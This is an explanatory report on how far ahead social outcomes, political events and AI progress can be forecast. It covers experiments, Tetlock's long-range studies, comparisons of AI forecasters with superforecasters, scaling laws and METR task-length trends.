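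Moore's forecast was also partly a plan. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of the advances that chipmakers and their suppliers would need, and by when, to keep pace with it. Companies that planned for slower progress expected to fall behind, and Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy. But expecting progress did not guarantee it. Chipmakers also wanted processors' clock speeds to keep rising, but these levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot.

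Forecasts about AI could speed up its development by attracting investment or slow it down by prompting regulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this effect, called reflexivity, among the limitations of current methods. Companies adapt to rules as well as forecasts, which is one reason Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, wants regulators to keep revising their rules.

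### Running history more than once

Nobody knows how much more slowly chips would have improved without Moore's forecast, because the industry has only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006) avoided this problem by creating several histories. They set up an online music market where 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this larger group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

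Different songs became hits in different worlds, even though the worlds had the same songs and the same kind of audience. A song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently. Hits were also bigger in all eight worlds than in that group. Both effects grew in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Quality still mattered. The songs that people preferred when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

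A textbook model called Pólya's urn shows how early luck can decide an outcome that later events preserve. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but before the first draw it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If 70 of the first 100 draws are red, the final share will very probably lie between 60 and 80 percent.

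In the music market, more research on the songs or the audience in general would not have let anyone predict which songs would become hits in which world. Salganik, Dodds and Watts call this unpredictability inherent. In principle, someone who knew the order in which particular people would arrive, and what each would do, might have predicted the hits. But nobody has such data in advance, so it makes little practical difference whether the unpredictability is inherent.

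False information about popularity can also become true. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the popularity ranking that people saw. Most songs then moved towards their false popularity, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole, partly because the best songs recovered in the long run.

Artificial markets are much simpler than real ones. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues used 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015 to predict how many times people would share a post containing a link. They trained their models on the first three weeks of data and tested them on the last. They measured accuracy by R², a skill score based on squared errors, on which 0 matches always guessing the average and 1 is again a perfect score.

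Models that used only the content of the link, including how well it had done before, scored below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as follower count, raised the score to nearly 0.2. Adding the user's average number of past shares raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data. That one variable did almost as well as all the others together, which suggests that more data of the same kind would add little, though a new kind of data could still add a lot.

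Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades, or chains of sharing, on an artificial network of 7 million users to find out how well a perfectly informed forecaster could predict cascade size. The forecaster knew who had started each cascade and exactly how catchy the item was. When all items were equally catchy, R² was 0.93, with the remaining variation due to chance. When catchiness varied by about 15 percent from item to item, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew every value. This is probably because the catchiest items occasionally set off enormous cascades whose size depends largely on chance. Errors on a few such cascades have a large effect on R², so another measure of accuracy might give a less severe limit. The simulated network was also far simpler than the real one.

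*Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) is more optimistic, but it addresses a different question. It reports strong results in predicting whether a cascade that has already reached a certain size will outgrow the typical cascade that reaches that size. This fits the urn model, in which the outcome becomes predictable after the early draws. Martin and colleagues object that this amounts to predicting that something will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today. Such forecasts can help someone who is still able to respond after launch, but not someone who must decide before it.

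### Individual lives and national trends

Popularity may be unusually hard to predict because it depends heavily on imitation. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict more ordinary outcomes. For the challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams data from a long-running study of American families who had a child around the year 2000. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. They had up to 12,942 pieces of information about each child, collected between birth and age 9.

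The best models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model. For grades, the highest R² was 0.19. Accuracy was low for all six outcomes, although *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that differing base rates make their scores hard to compare.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, with extra weight on children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

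prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among children whose recorded data are identical. No algorithm can remove it, because those children look the same in the data. The error is irreducible only for a given set of data, so adding a survey question can reduce it. Learning error arises when an algorithm misjudges the average outcome for children with identical data.

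The interviews turned up three sources of irreducible error. First, some events happened after the last survey. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of school. Charles, whose predicted grade average was 3.15 out of 4, got 1.75 in a term when he took online classes in the basement and often played video games instead. Second, the survey missed some facts that could have been known earlier. Lola did much better than predicted, and an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble. Third, some answers were too coarse. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, which did not convey that the two physically fought.

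More questions would capture some of this, but they make learning harder. Even if every variable were a yes or no, the data would allow 2^12,942 combinations, and the teams had grades for only 2,121 children. An expert who cut the list to 1,000 variables and considered them only singly and in pairs would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate. So adding children reduces learning error, while adding questions reduces irreducible error but may increase learning error.

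These interviews can't show how much of the error came from each source. People asked to explain a surprising result usually find an explanation, and similar misfortunes may have happened to children whose grades matched the predictions. Lundberg and colleagues tried to limit bias by not telling the lead interviewer the predicted or actual grades. Bella's case is still the clearest evidence of a real limit on prediction, since no survey at age 9 could have recorded a death that came later. A forecast one day ahead would leave much less time for such events, and the researchers expect it to be more accurate.

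National averages should be easier to predict, because individual misfortunes largely cancel out. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) tested this in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, using 12 monthly US series, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received 39 months of past data and forecast the next 12 months. The organisers compared their forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with three mechanical baselines: the historical average, a random walk from recent values, and a straight-line trend.

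The scientists beat all three baselines in only one of the 12 series, and they beat the public in four. Six months later, 120 teams made new forecasts with more recent data and beat all the baselines in five series. On polarisation, their error was about twice that of the straight-line forecast. Only one of the top teams from the first round was among the winners of the second, so luck probably accounted for much of the early success.

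The tournament is weak evidence about what is predictable in principle. The first round began just as the pandemic was disrupting the trends the teams had to work from, and the scientists improved when they had newer data, which shows that some of their error was avoidable. Teams did better when they used simpler models, relied on past data and had expertise in the subject. In the tournament, knowing theories of social change did not, on average, make people good at forecasting it over a year. Experts' longer track records support this finding, though some forecasters do considerably better.

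### Would AI do better?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that much of this unpredictability will remain even with AI. In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), he says that no AI could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become famous worldwide, or in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency two years later. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data, not randomness. In his view, nobody can collect data on all the interacting influences that decide whether two people fall in love or how an election turns out. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* explains that he draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that complex systems were in practice impossible to predict in detail, and that he uses the Fragile Families Challenge as evidence.

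Sunstein concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even these outcomes, and that one with rich data might give an accurate range of probabilities, which could narrow as AI improves. He also accepts that algorithms already make some predictions better than people do. In a talk reported in Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not*, he described cases in which they beat judges and doctors. But he insists that for some questions the range will never narrow enough to matter.

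The strongest reply to Sunstein is that forecasts should be compared with the judgment of the people who now make the decisions, not held to a standard of certainty. In 2006, a forecaster who gave Obama a 10 percent chance of winning when others gave him 2 percent would have had valuable information. A model can be inaccurate in absolute terms and still predict better than the people now deciding. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that using an algorithm for bail decisions could cut the number of people held before trial by 40 percent with no increase in crime.

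The lack of data may also be less permanent than Sunstein suggests, because AI can use records that earlier methods couldn't. *Large language models predict cognition and education* describes using language models to analyse essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Predictions of cognitive ability and education based on this analysis were about as good as, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessments. The result comes from a single generation in one country and concerns traits that change slowly, so it is weak evidence about how predictable elections or fame are. But it shows that we can't infer the limit for life outcomes in general from the Challenge's R² of 0.19 for school grades.

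This reply works best for outcomes like grades, where better records could help. It works less well for the hits in the music market, which depended on events that had not yet happened when a forecast would have been useful. An AI that publishes its forecasts also has to account for how people will react to them, and there may be no forecast that stays correct once people have reacted.

AI could make some things harder to predict. If it speeds up research, it will produce more of the discoveries that Popper said nobody could describe in advance. If rival companies or armies all rely on AI forecasts, each will gain by acting in ways the others' systems don't predict. It is unclear whether better forecasting will outweigh these effects, and the answer may differ between kinds of outcome. Finding out will require recording forecasts before the events and scoring them afterwards.

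## How far ahead have forecasters been shown to see?

Meteorologists can measure a three-week forecast horizon with a single year of forecasts. Anyone testing 25-year forecasts in politics or economics has to record them and wait 25 years to check them. Very few people have done this, so most of the evidence on human foresight covers lead times between a few months and five years.

### Experts over five years

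The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock asked specialists to give probabilities for political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. A typical question was whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. He compared their answers with those of educated people from other fields, with base rates, and with random guessing.

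The specialists struggled to beat the outsiders, and also to beat base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the claim, often made by critics of experts, that the book showed the specialists doing no better than the chimpanzee. Beating the base rate is much harder than beating chance. If growth stays about the same in 60 percent of cases, someone who knows only that will easily beat a chimpanzee that gives each answer a one-in-three chance, but will have shown no forecasting skill.

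*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, corrects the common claim that experts' accuracy falls to chance after five years. Accuracy in Tetlock's data did decline towards chance, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed when he first heard the claim. Tetlock's book reports only two groups of forecasts, those for one or two years ahead and those for roughly three to five, because few longer-range forecasts had come due. These two points show that accuracy was falling but are too few to show how far ahead forecasters have any skill.

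Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, identified superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But most of the project's questions were about events one to six months away, so nobody knows whether superforecasters have a similar advantage when forecasting decades ahead.

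### Experts over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked small groups of forecasters, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some longer-range questions. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored them.

Both groups considered 21 possible nuclear powers, including "any terrorist group", and estimated the chance that each would test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country would lose territory to a secessionist movement or a border between two states would move. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly. Nobody could be expected to name the US president 25 years ahead, but predicting that Iceland is unlikely to build a bomb takes no expertise.

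After 25 years, the answer was yes for five of the 42 proliferation questions (India's in the 1988 set, and Pakistan's and North Korea's in both sets) and for nine of the 40 border questions.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with "no change", which gives every event a probability of zero, and with the base rate. They calculated the base rate from what happened in the years after the forecasts. Nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known it, so it is harder to beat than a base rate estimated at the time. The table shows average Brier scores. The skill figures are approximate because the published scores have only two decimal places.

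| Topic and lead time | No change | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists | Specialists' skill over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
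| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 over the three periods, against 0.057 for non-specialists. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the specialists were better at telling countries apart, with a resolution of 0.046, twice the non-specialists' 0.023. On average, the specialists gave a 72 percent chance to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9 percent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 percent for the non-specialists.

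One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues chose this example after the outcomes were known, but they report that the specialists' forecasts as a whole fit the same reasoning.

Specialists predicted border changes no better than non-specialists did (0.097 against 0.092). One plausible explanation is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political scientists lack comparably firm knowledge of why borders change.

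Brier scores worsened by about 0.002 a year for proliferation and 0.005 a year for borders. Skill has to be judged against the base rate, whose score also worsens because more borders move in 25 years than in five. It worsened by about 0.004 a year on both topics. The proliferation specialists' errors grew more slowly than that, and the specialists were still well ahead of the base rate after 25 years. The border forecasters' errors grew slightly faster, and the forecasters had lost most of their skill by then, so 25 years may be close to the forecast horizon for borders.

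Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study is too small and improvised to settle much. Only four forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 described themselves as proliferation specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. Forecasters gave probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round down to zero any probability closer to zero than to 10 percent. Zeros made up 65 percent of all answers. Because a 4 percent chance and a one-in-a-million chance are both recorded as zero, the scale is poorly suited to studying rare disasters.

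The evidence also covers fewer separate events than it has data points. The test comparing proliferation specialists with non-specialists uses 126 data points, but most countries appear in it six times, once for each combination of two starting years and three periods.

The timing of the events matters even more, because the questions were about what would happen *within* 25 years. Pakistan's test came only a year after the 1997 forecasts. Four of the five successes on the 25-year list happened within about ten years, and the fifth, North Korea's test, came 18 years after the 1988 forecasts. The good 25-year scores therefore mainly reflect foresight over about a decade and correct judgments that countries such as Brazil and Sweden would stay non-nuclear.

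Forecasters also had trouble extending a risk over a longer period. If the chance of an event in one period is *f* and stays constant, the chance of at least one event in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^T

If the risk is constant, a 10 percent chance over five years becomes 41 percent over 25 years. Most forecasts that started at 10 percent or more rose by less than constant risk implies. That is an error only if the risk really is constant, but the proliferation specialists, who were more accurate, also came closest to the constant-risk figures.

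The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, the proliferation specialists gave an average of 5 percent and the others gave 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. A single outcome can't show whether the specialists judged the risk well or were lucky. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40 and 42 percent, which nobody can score until 2097 unless someone uses a nuclear weapon in combat before then.

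Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the results and extended them to 100 years. Just after year 50, the forecasters' projected error on borders matches that of someone who always says 50 percent. The proliferation specialists' projected error is still lower than that baseline after 100 years. But always saying 50 percent is a very weak baseline for rare events, and a curve fitted to three lead times is weak evidence about the next 75 years.

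People who think long-range political forecasting is impossible can fairly object that the researchers chose favourable topics in a calm period. But the proliferation result is hard to reconcile with the view that such forecasting is impossible in all cases. Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two sides design the next test together. Each side would choose questions it expects the other to get wrong and state beforehand what result would change its mind.

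### Grading old predictions

Grading predictions that people made decades ago would be much quicker. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many are too vague to grade. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but "reliable" could mean many different levels of accuracy. Some are precise but hard to check, because sources disagree or nobody collected the right figures. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so a reader can't tell a confident mistake from a tentative one. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since they rarely expected anyone to check.

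Another problem is the lack of a baseline. In 1972, for example, someone forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure was about 370. The forecast was much closer than assuming no change from 1972, which would have given 327, but only about 7 parts per million closer than extending the previous decade's rise in a straight line, which would have given about 353. A futurist who predicts only quantities that rise steadily can make many nearly correct forecasts without much insight.

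Open Philanthropy then paid for a larger study, with a plan published in advance, to grade at least 400 long-range forecasts from old documents. Muehlhauser found the results hard to learn from, partly for the same reasons.

Forecasting websites have better records, because their users state probabilities and the sites log the dates. The blogger niplav used data from two of them, PredictionBook and Metaculus, to estimate the lead time at which accuracy falls to chance. The estimate depended almost entirely on the method. For Metaculus, one curve fitted to all the forecasts gave 3.6 years and another gave a single day. Comparing forecasts made at different times on the same question gave an average of more than 10²⁰ years, presumably because accuracy changed so little during some questions that the fitted curve was almost flat. Comparing different questions can mislead too, because people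 ask different things about next week than about the next decade, and the long-range questions may be easier.

### Do AI forecasters see further?

AI systems can forecast thousands of questions cheaply, which makes their accuracy easier to measure than people's. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from datasets, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by a tenth. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In 2024, 39 superforecasters answered 200 of the questions, and their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better). The median forecasts of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best language model scored 0.122.

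AI systems have improved quickly since then. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported in early 2026 that the superforecasters led AI by only 0.017 points, and extrapolated that it would catch up in November.

Parity probably came sooner than that. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system was Cassi AI's. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41 percent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was about 15 percent, so the case for parity was weaker. These results don't prove parity, because a test can fail to detect a real difference.

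Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the result, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human scores all date from 2024 and that the AI systems have answered different questions since. The Institute adjusts for question difficulty but accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

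Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters had worked largely alone. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss each other's forecasts for roughly the second half of a nine-day exercise. But the study did not let the superforecasters keep updating their forecasts over the following months, as they normally do.

A more serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the market prices they receive with some questions. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found that none reliably beat the price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. But the superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat it either, so the data don't show a human advantage that copying could explain.

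Metaculus ran a test in spring 2026 that avoids both the old human scores and any copying from the human experts. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions, and the site hid their forecasts from the bots. It then compared their combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots, using this score for each yes-or-no question:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

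In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, or about 1 percent less, a gap that chance could easily explain. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, which also includes human forecasters, and other AIs came second and fifth. A forecaster who works with one of the competing companies had cautioned in August, in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, that such tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

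All of these results concern the near future. The Metaculus questions came due between January and May 2026, and the Cup covers four months. ForecastBench collects forecasts on dataset questions from 7 days to ten years ahead, but the 2024 comparison with superforecasters used only those up to 180 days ahead.

The newest systems have even shorter records. The Institute adds a system to its main ranking 50 days after its first forecasts, and Cassi's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026. If it started forecasting that day, only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts had come due when the Institute announced likely parity. Market questions can concern more distant events, but ForecastBench scores them against the current market price until the outcome is known. A system can therefore score well on a distant event by matching the market price.

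*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) gives some direct evidence on how AI forecasts worsen as lead time grows. It compared models' forecasts of numerical series with a seasonal version of "no change", which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. Given only past numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 beat this baseline at short lead times but not at medium or long ones. Information about outside influences on each series cut their overall errors by 41 and 30 percent respectively, though it helped less at longer lead times. A system with specialised forecasting tools beat GPT-5.6 Sol with the same information by 5 percent at short lead times and 23 percent at long ones. Better methods can therefore extend how far ahead some quantities can be forecast, but the study didn't test forecasts of wars or inventions decades ahead.

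There are good reasons to doubt that parity over months carries over to such questions. AI forecasters owe much of their success to fast and thorough research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Such research works when the relevant evidence already exists, but a question about 2050 depends much more on events and discoveries that nobody has recorded yet. The border questions also showed that skill may not transfer between topics.

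Short-range records still deserve some weight. Tetlock and colleagues argue that ignoring them would require certainty that past skill no longer matters. In their data, the forecasters who were more accurate on five-year forecasts also lost accuracy more slowly at longer ranges. That is a reason to prefer a forecaster with a good record to one without, but it doesn't show that either has any skill at forecasting 30 years ahead.

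Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists long-range AI forecasting as an open problem. It suggests that the ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it to forecast them. For instance, researchers could ask a model trained only on text from before 1990 for 25-year forecasts and score them the same day. They would have to keep later text out of the training data, and because they would choose the questions with hindsight, the future could look easier to foresee than it was.

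The alternative is to wait for ForecastBench's first three-year forecasts to come due in 2027 and its first ten-year forecasts in 2034. By then, developers will have long since replaced the systems that made these forecasts.

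## How far ahead can AI progress be forecast?

A forecast of AI progress may be about the number of chips in data centres, how well a model predicts text, whether it can repair a faulty program, or how many jobs AI will take over. These are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to forecast. Each depends partly on the one before, but someone who knew exactly how much computing power the world would have in 2030 would still know little about jobs that year.

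### Computing power and training loss

Much of the computing power that AI developers will use in two years is already on order, because data centres take years to plan and build. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about data centre capacity in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. The world's largest data centres had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecast for the end of 2030 was 92 gigawatts among experts, 86 among superforecasters and 83 among the public, all within the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and some panellists thought the building boom was a bubble. But Sarma and colleagues count computing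 power and investment among the inputs to AI forecasts that have predictive value, because chip trends follow from the economics of hardware and investors risk their own money.

Developers can also predict how more computing power will affect a model's training loss. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. This is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted their loss with the formula

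L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both about 3.2 times larger takes ten times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.86. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws.

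OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss of its GPT-4 model from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But a scaling law only predicts the loss for a given amount of computing and a fixed method. It does not predict when someone will pay for that computing, and a new method can change the law's constants. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI has now published how its models' perplexity improved over time and proposed that developers use perplexity to pace their progress. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so the two measures carry the same information.

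### From training loss to abilities

A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 means that a model predicts text better on average. A developer can't tell from this whether the model can now find security flaws, because very little of the text in that average is about security.

Success on long tasks is especially hard to forecast, because a small error in predicting accuracy per step can become a large error in predicting success on the whole task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 0.6 percent of such tasks. At 99 percent per step it completes 37 percent of them, and at 99.9 percent it completes 90 percent. A forecaster who expects 98 percent per step when the true figure is 99 will predict a 13 percent success rate instead of 37. Real systems can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which makes success less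 sensitive to accuracy per step, but the forecaster must then also predict how often they will do so.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho examined published data on whether the loss of small models predicts how larger models perform on particular tests. They found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as using a different set of text to measure the loss, could change the trend completely.

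Much of the recent progress also came from a later stage of training. Developers now let models practise on problems with checkable answers, which produces "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared four measures of ability with a straight-line trend from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of them. Those three were best fitted by separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. Someone who knew in 2023 exactly how training loss would change would still have missed this change in ability, because it came from a new method. Epoch AI could not determine the new rate precisely, since several other curves fitted any single measure about as well.

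### Measuring ability by task length

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Its staff time experts on software and research tasks, or estimate how long they would take, and then have each model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent. METR calls this length a "time horizon", but this report calls it "task length" to avoid confusion with the forecast horizon. At 50 percent success, the task length was 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025.

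The estimated growth rate of task length depends on which years and tasks go into the calculation. METR revised its task set in early 2026, from 170 to 228 tasks, and published doubling times for both versions. The last column shows how much task length would grow in two years at the revised rate.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth in two years |
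|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 300-fold |

METR thinks the trend changed because the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. So a forecaster who extended the trend since 2024 would have got quite different results depending on which of two reasonable selections of tasks they used.

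A difference of a few months in doubling time leads to very different forecasts within a few years. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. If task length doubles every 7 months, it grows 11-fold in two years and 380-fold in five. If it doubles every 3.5 months, it grows about 116-fold in two years and 145,000-fold in five. The faster forecast is therefore 11 times the slower one after two years and 380 times after five.

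Forecasts of *when* task length will reach a given level are less sensitive to the assumed growth rate. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes seven doublings, which is 49 months at the slower rate and 24 at the faster one. Two forecasters who disagree widely about how capable AI will be in 2031 may differ by only a couple of years about when it will reach a particular threshold.

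Frontier models are also nearing the limit of what METR can measure. In the current version of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. In early 2026 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a human about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the 131-day doubling rate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

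Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the 2 to 30 minute range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress look faster in those years. This can't fully explain the rapid progress, because the newest models are well past that range and the length of tasks they can complete has kept growing quickly.

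Task length also varies by kind of work. METR (2026) reports that task lengths are similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when models use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models process images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's task length for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

Naam objects more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messy. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend would suggest. This evidence is important because it concerns the work that forecasters care about. However, four months is a short period for estimating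 a growth rate, staff may hand over harder tasks as the systems improve, and Naam had almost no data from Anthropic.

### How forecasters have done

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. So far 38 of its 172 questions have answers, and the questions about human extinction are still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the 38 answers with the forecasts.

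Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability they gave to the results AI systems achieved. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU covers academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

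On the olympiad, the two groups' Brier scores would be 0.95 and 0.84, both terrible. The log score separates them more clearly, at −3.8 and −2.5. Another surprise came in November 2026, sixteen months after the olympiad result, when Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem open since 1859.

Forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they do not underestimate technological progress in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

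Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate and far better than members of the public. But over periods of two to three years, the typical individual failed to beat a forecast of either "no change" or a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, with weak evidence that it beat "no change" but none that it beat the trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours these baselines.

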